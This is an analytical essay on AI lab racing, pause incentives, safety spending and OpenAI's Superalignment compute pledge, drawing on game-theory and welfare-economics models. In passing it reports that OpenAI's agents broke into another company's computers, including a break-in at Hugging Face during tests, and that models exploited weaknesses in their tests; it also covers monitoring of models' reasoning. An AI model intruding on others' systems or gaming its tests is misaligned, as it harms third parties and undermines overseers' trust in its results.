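Even a very reckless lab might pause for eleven days. Gan's racing labs accept a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, but one of them would lose almost nothing by pausing that long. The delay would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1 percent in relative terms, which would roughly offset the lab's lower chance of winning and the delay in its payoff. OpenAI's pause is therefore compatible with either a high or a low risk tolerance.

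OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. An agent that breaks into another company's computers can expose its developer to lawsuits and drive away customers, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a lab that ignored the risk of a shared catastrophe might have stopped for these reasons until it had closed the gap.

The pauses show that OpenAI will stop training for at least some of the faults it finds, and that a lab can stop for a few days without an agreement. Frequent pauses would be more expensive. Four eleven-day pauses in a year would lower OpenAI's chance of winning by about 2.4 percentage points, an expected loss of $24 billion for every $1 trillion the prize is worth. A pause that OpenAI continued after repairing the fault, to give safety research time to catch up, would be stronger evidence of a low risk tolerance.

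### Why rivals who want to stop may keep going

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that and it would be better for the world, but "an enforceable agreement" was very hard to reach. In September, Altman, Hassabis and Musk said they supported Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier.

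Such statements are easy to make when the condition is unlikely to be met. If they are sincere, though, each lab would be willing to stop if it could be sure the others would stop too. That makes the labs different from Gan's racers, each of whom would gain by speeding up even if the others kept to the common speed.

*Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, explains when this can happen. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they can keep earning money from what they have built.

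A firm keeps going as long as the percentage gain in profit from advancing exceeds the risk of disaster, so multiplying all profits by the same number doesn't change its decision. Suppose its business is worth $100 billion, and another month of research would raise that by 3 percent but carries a 2 percent risk of disaster. The firm gains $3 billion and expects to lose about $2 billion, so it continues. If the business were worth $10 trillion, it would gain $300 billion and expect to lose about $200 billion, so it would make the same choice.

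The source of the growth in profit does matter. In one of their examples, two firms share a prize that grows as the technology improves, and the more advanced firm gets a larger share. The next table uses their numbers for the prize and the hazard. It assumes that two evenly matched firms can each see immediately when the other stops, and it gives the chance of a disaster before the furthest point they could reach.

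| Growth in profit from a larger prize | Growth in profit from taking the rival's share | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 25% | 58% |
| 30% | 50% | 78% |

The growth rates are per unit of progress. If the firms could commit to stopping together, they would stop at the 22 percent point in every row, because neither can take the other's share when both advance at the same speed. The danger beyond that point comes from the part of the prize that depends on being ahead.

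A bigger market can even make firms stop earlier. In another example, better technology lowers a firm's costs. When demand is higher, firms already earn good profits, so the same cut in costs raises profit by a smaller percentage. When the market-size parameter rises from 5 to 7, the furthest firms go falls from 0.59 to 0.25 units of progress. At 9, they stop immediately.

### Slow detection and distrust

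Firms in this model can stop together because neither has to fear that the other will continue for long. Once advancing further does a firm more harm than good, it will stop if it sees its rival stop. If it is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, the rival loses ground while the danger continues.

How quickly a rival must notice that a firm has stopped depends on the risk of disaster and the firms' patience. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a race would end in disaster after one year on average, if their unit of time is a year. If the rival will race until it learns that the firm has stopped, the firm does better by stopping first as long as the rival would notice within 15 years on average. At 15 years, the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of noticing before a disaster, but that is enough because the survivors keep their profits permanently. With a discount rate of 50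 percent a year instead of 10, the rival would have to notice within three years on average. If noticing takes longer than the limit for the firms' discount rate, both may race forever, because neither gains by stopping alone.

Even with fast detection, each firm would rather stop second, because the firm that continues a little longer ends up slightly ahead. The lead is small and the wait is short, but the technology still advances further than it would with immediate detection.

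Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be the kind that never stops. A real lab might suspect this of a rival that thinks the danger is small. In the next table, which uses their numbers, each firm believes there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | What willing firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Stop together on an agreed date, or race for ever |
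| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Only race for ever |
| Less than 7 months | Stop first and expect a willing rival to follow |

A small improvement in monitoring can therefore keep firms from stopping, even though a larger one would help them stop. An agreement to stop on a set date works if waiting to check on the rival is too dangerous. If firms can find out somewhat sooner whether the rival has stopped, each prefers to check before stopping, so neither stops. If they can find out sooner still, one firm can safely stop first.

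An 8 percent chance can be enough only because the race in the example is so deadly. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1 and the average detection time were six months, a firm would stop first only if it saw at least about a 19 percent chance that its rival was willing to stop. An accident that persuades both labs that the danger is greater could therefore help them stop. Tan doubts that such a warning would slow a race, but players in Tan's model, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's, cannot respond when a rival stops.

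### When firms can pause and start again

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, is closer to what OpenAI did because it lets firms change speed at any time. In its setup, safety research advances at a fixed pace, and the danger begins when the best model is more capable than that research can handle. Pacing means developing models only as fast as safety research advances. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until the research catches up.

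Suppose that full-speed development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 15 percent, and that every model beyond the safe level carries the same hazard. Fudenberg and Koh's main result then gives these ranges for the yearly hazard:

| Speed of safety research, compared with full-speed development | Firms can't keep pacing | Racing and pacing can both last | Racing can't last |
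|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 2.5% | 2.5–10% | Above 10% |
| 80% | Below 1% | 1–4% | Above 4% |

When both firms race, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. If both pace at half speed, they lose half of that growth, so both prefer pacing when the hazard is above 2.5 percent. But a firm whose rival always races gives up half of its own 20 percent growth by slowing down, so it keeps racing unless the hazard exceeds 10 percent. Between those limits, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research lowers both limits because firms then give up less growth by pacing.

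In their summary, Fudenberg and Koh list high current profits among the conditions that favour pacing. But the limits in their theorem depend on percentage growth, so multiplying all profits by ten would not change them. A higher return to progress favours racing. If a firm's own development raised its profit by 30 percent a year instead of 20, the limits in the first row would rise to 7.5 and 15 percent.

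High current profits favour pacing when they make the percentage gain from progress smaller. Suppose another year of development would add $5 billion to a lab's yearly profit and carry a 10 percent risk of disaster. A lab that earns $10 billion a year would continue because its profit would grow by 50 percent, while a lab that earns $100 billion would stop because its profit would grow by only 5 percent. By this reasoning, Google has more to lose from racing than OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on future growth for most of their value.

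Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. If safety research runs at half speed and the discount rate is 10 percent, firms facing a 5 percent hazard could keep pacing even if each could hide a new model for 4.7 years. At a 3 percent hazard, they could keep pacing only if each revealed its models within about 11 months. Prompt disclosure therefore matters most when the hazard is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

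### How labs could check on one another

Rivals learned of OpenAI's pauses mainly because OpenAI announced them. The September announcement came within days, fast enough for the firms in these models, but a competitor that suspected a trick had no independent way to confirm that training had stopped.

Outside evaluators could solve part of this problem. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. METR, which also has people inside Anthropic, could in principle tell each lab whether the other had stopped, but the work OpenAI described doesn't include this.

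OpenAI has also begun to propose limits for every lab. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary written with the help of AI, describes a post in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for a series of thresholds at which a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. They write that OpenAI's own pause weakened its competitive position. They leave open where the first threshold should be and how a lab would pass it.

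OpenAI also decided to publish how its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. If every lab did this promptly, rivals could see who was slowing down. But a lab could keep its best model out of the published figures, so those figures would need independent checks. In its October policy paper, OpenAI asks governments to help with monitoring and to change labs' incentives. Government help would matter most when labs distrust one another, because a government inspector could check all of them, including those that had never offered to pause.

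## Safety spending and OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

A pause delays a lab, while most other safety work uses its chips, staff and money. In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about how much of these resources a lab would give. It set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and in *Introducing Superalignment* it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to that problem over the next four years.

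### What became of the pledge

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the pledged amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of the six said a shortage of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

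Most of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever did not return to work after Altman came back, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other groups.

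None of this proves that OpenAI broke its word, because the pledge was vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The words "secured to date" also fixed the amount at the 2023 level, so OpenAI could have kept the pledge while spending a shrinking share of its compute on alignment. If its compute has doubled every six months since then, as labs' compute does in Gan's model, a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 was 5 percent of its compute a year later and 0.3 percent after three years. Still, a company that meant to give the team a fifth of its compute would probably not have refused it routine extra computing time.

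OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. A few months later, a group of senators asked in *Letter to OpenAI* (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024) whether the company would honour its pledge. NDTV reported that OpenAI said it would. Altman wrote that the commitment was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

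The 2023 announcement partly supports that reading, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described this as additional to its work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If product safety counts towards the 20 percent, the promise is much easier to keep. Altman also left out the words "secured to date". If he meant a fifth of all the compute OpenAI has now, the promise is far larger. The four years end in July 2027, and without published accounts outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept either version of the promise.

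### What is known about safety resources in 2026

OpenAI's most specific recent figure is also 20 percent, but it compares the compute used for the new monitoring with the compute used for the work being monitored. If that work took up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would use 2 percent of the total. If it took up half, monitoring would use 10 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that the company didn't say what share of its compute it monitors and that it won't pass the cost on to customers.

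Estimates of how labs divide their compute are better, but they separate research from customers, not safety from everything else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) collects several:

| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
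| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

All of these shares include some safety research. They show that the two labs have plenty of research compute, but not how much of it goes to safety. Anthropic also had plenty of cash. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of that before its listing.

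Staff figures are rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and that their number was growing by 21 percent a year. One reader guessed from the labs' hiring that the number of people working on capabilities was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. OpenAI alone had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. If the true rates were 21 and 35 percent, the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers would fall by about 42 percent in five years.

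Axios reported that several senior alignment researchers and the head of ethics had left OpenAI by August 2026. The critics' coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit's safety committee, which consists of part-time directors, had any staff of its own to oversee the company. The nonprofit's stake was by then worth close to $200 billion. However, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others.

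### Why the figures are hard to compare

Much safety work also improves the product. In August, OpenAI listed among its alignment measures training models to be honest about what they have done and to stop exploiting weaknesses in their tests. Customers who pay for a coding agent want both. Protecting a model from theft is a safety measure that also protects the lab's most valuable property.

The share of its resources that a lab reports spending on safety depends on what it counts. A lab that spends 3 percent of its compute on controlling future systems, 7 percent on monitoring its agents and 15 percent on making its models follow instructions could truthfully report a safety share of 3, 10 or 25 percent. It can also compare safety with all its compute or only with research, and can count dollars, chips or people. Labs may also differ on whether to count someone on a product team who spends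 one day a week on safety.

The narrow figure matters most for the effect of the prize on safety. A lab that expects to sell more will spend more on making its agents reliable anyway, because customers pay for reliability. Customers don't pay extra for research on controlling a system that doesn't exist yet, so a hurried lab is most likely to cut that research, which is what OpenAI promised its Superalignment team the compute for.

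### How much risk growth could justify

Nobody can say exactly what labs spend on safety, but two papers by the Stanford economist Charles Jones offer a benchmark for what society would want them to spend. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he assumed that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how much risk people should accept for that growth.

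The answer depends mostly on the *curvature of utility*, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. When someone's spending doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if the curvature is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. If the curvature is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, no matter how much people spend.

A simplified version with a single, permanent rise in consumption shows how much this matters. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, or about 4.5 times what an average American consumes in a year. The table gives the largest risk of death that such a person should accept. The second column is for someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

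| Consumption rises | Only money counts | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 13% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 90% | 34% | 17% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 61% | 18% | 10% |

With a curvature of 2, a thousandfold rise justifies hardly more risk than a tenfold one, because a tenfold rise already brings people near the ceiling. Even a much larger estimate of AGI's value, such as Russell's $13,500 trillion, is therefore a poor argument for accepting more danger, except for somebody whose attitude to risk matches the second column. A fund with small stakes in many companies more or less fits that description.

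Longer lives change the result because a second forty years can be as good as the first. If AI doubled people's remaining years and did nothing else for them, they should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Jones also found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality. The table and this example include only people alive today, and anyone who cares about future generations would accept less risk.

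### How much society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making it safer. The country should keep spending until the last dollar does as much good through safety as it would through consumption. That gives the paper's main equation:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}$$

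Here *s* is the share of GDP spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption.

In a cautious example, Jones sets the effectiveness of spending at 0.01, so spending 1 percent more lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level. The example assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over two decades. It values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and the value of a life in years of consumption gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk.

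His full model gives a higher figure, 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes that half of the 1 percent risk can be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The equation still holds at the optimum, but with an effectiveness of 0.275, a remaining risk of 0.67 percent and a value of life of about 102. The gap between 1.8 and 15.8 percent comes almost entirely from the assumption that spending is 27 times as effective.

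Nobody knows how well safety spending reduces the risk from AI, so Jones ran 10 million simulations. They varied the risk from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that spending could remove from none to all.

| | Risk of up to 2% | Risk of up to 10% | Risk of up to 2%, with some weight on future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending | 8.1% of GDP | 20.7% | 18.4% |
| Runs with at least 1% of GDP | 65% | 87% | 84% |
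| Runs with no spending at all | 33% | 13% | 15% |

In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend is zero because the risk is tiny or money barely reduces it. For example, the best amount would be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and nothing else in the baseline changed. Jones chose the ranges himself, so 65 percent is not the probability that society should spend 1 percent of GDP. But AI researchers typically estimate a risk of 5 to 10 percent, well above his baseline.

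For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to fight a disease with a mortality of about 0.3 percent. He doesn't claim this was the right amount, and the pandemic was short.

One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. If each of the world's 600 technical safety researchers cost $10 million a year, including chips, they would cost $6 billion, a fiftieth of that. The gap is so large that errors in either number hardly matter, but $300 billion wouldn't necessarily be well spent next year, because 600 people can't supervise fifty times the work. Jones's model also leaves out the option of waiting, which may improve safety more than spending does if Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two.

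### Why a lab would choose less

A lab that behaved exactly as its owners wanted would still spend far less than Jones recommends, because most of the people a catastrophe would kill don't own it. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A lab worth $2 trillion has less than a thousandth of that at stake. Counting the lives of 5,000 staff would add only $50 billion.

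Suppose this lab has no rivals and faces a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, half of which it could remove. Each $4 billion it spends on safety halves the remaining removable risk. The last two columns show what each cut in risk is worth, in billions of dollars.

| Safety spending | Cut in the risk (percentage points) | Worth to the lab | Worth to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $4 billion | 0.25 | 5 | 8,500 |
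| Second $4 billion | 0.125 | 2.5 | 4,250 |
| Third $4 billion | 0.06 | 1.3 | 2,125 |
| Twelfth $4 billion | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 4.2 |

The lab stops after the first $4 billion. Americans would want it to spend $48 billion.

Competition widens the gap, because safety work takes time as well as money. If the first step delays one of three evenly matched labs by half a month, and the prize is $1 trillion, Gan's figures for the value of a lead imply a loss of about $8 billion. That brings the step's cost to $12 billion, but it is still worth only $5 billion to the lab, so the lab spends nothing. Most of the $8 billion isn't a loss to society, because the chance of winning passes to another lab and AGI arrives at nearly the same time. (Delaying every lab could do more harm, since people might die waiting for cures that AI could bring.) The lab's spending also achieves less when it has rivals, because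 their models don't become safer unless they adopt the lab's methods, and Gan finds that labs race faster when safety improves.

Jones concludes that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, and wonders whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Raising $300 billion that way would take about 40 percent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest this year. A tax that heavy would slow the race however the government spent the money.

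*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* works out whether a lab that gives safety 11.5 percent of its compute should take those chips from customers or from capability research. They should come from research if it uses more than 64 percent of the lab's compute, and from customers if research uses less than 42 percent. In between, the answer depends on the model's other assumptions. Research accounts for 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, which suggests taking the chips from research, but that figure includes free users and internal use, so the true share could be lower. A lab in a race would rather take the chips from customers, because losing some revenue would hurt it less than reducing its chance of winning.

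### When a larger prize pays for more safety

The lab without rivals does spend more as it becomes more valuable. If it were worth $4 trillion instead of $2 trillion, the second step would be worth $5 billion, so it would spend $8 billion in total. Each further doubling of its value adds another $4 billion to its spending.

Something similar can happen in a race if one lab is far enough ahead. For a lab with a single rival and a stand-alone value of $1 trillion, the first safety step again costs $4 billion, delays the lab by half a month, and cuts the risk by 0.25 percentage points. In Gan's model, that delay lowers the lab's chance of winning by about 0.94 percentage points if its chance was even, but by only 0.18 points if its chance was 95 percent.

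| Chance of winning | Prize | Value of the added safety | Cost, including the lost chance | Worth doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 trillion | $3.8 billion | $13 billion | No |
| 50% | $10 trillion | $15 billion | $98 billion | No |
| 95% | $1 trillion | $4.9 billion | $5.8 billion | No |
| 95% | $10 trillion | $26 billion | $22 billion | Yes |

With the larger prize, the leader chooses to spend on safety, while the evenly matched lab has even more reason not to. The leader already expects to get nearly all of the prize, so a bigger one mainly gives it more to lose. But leads in AI have been short, and a lab that expects its rival to catch up within months will reason more like the evenly matched lab.

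Liability has a similar effect, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a lab's agents have a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. If the lab is worth $50 billion, it can lose only a tenth of that sum, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $250 million to it. A court could make a lab worth $2 trillion pay in full, so the same safeguard is worth $2.5 billion to that lab. Courts can therefore get a rich lab to spend more on safety than a poor one, even if both are equally careless by nature.

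OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits this pattern. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning were not running on the tests that ended in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI began paying for much wider monitoring after its models had harmed another company, though it may equally have done so because it was alarmed by what it found. Either way, the money went to preventing accidents whose victims could sue, while Superalignment was working on accidents that might leave no one able to sue.
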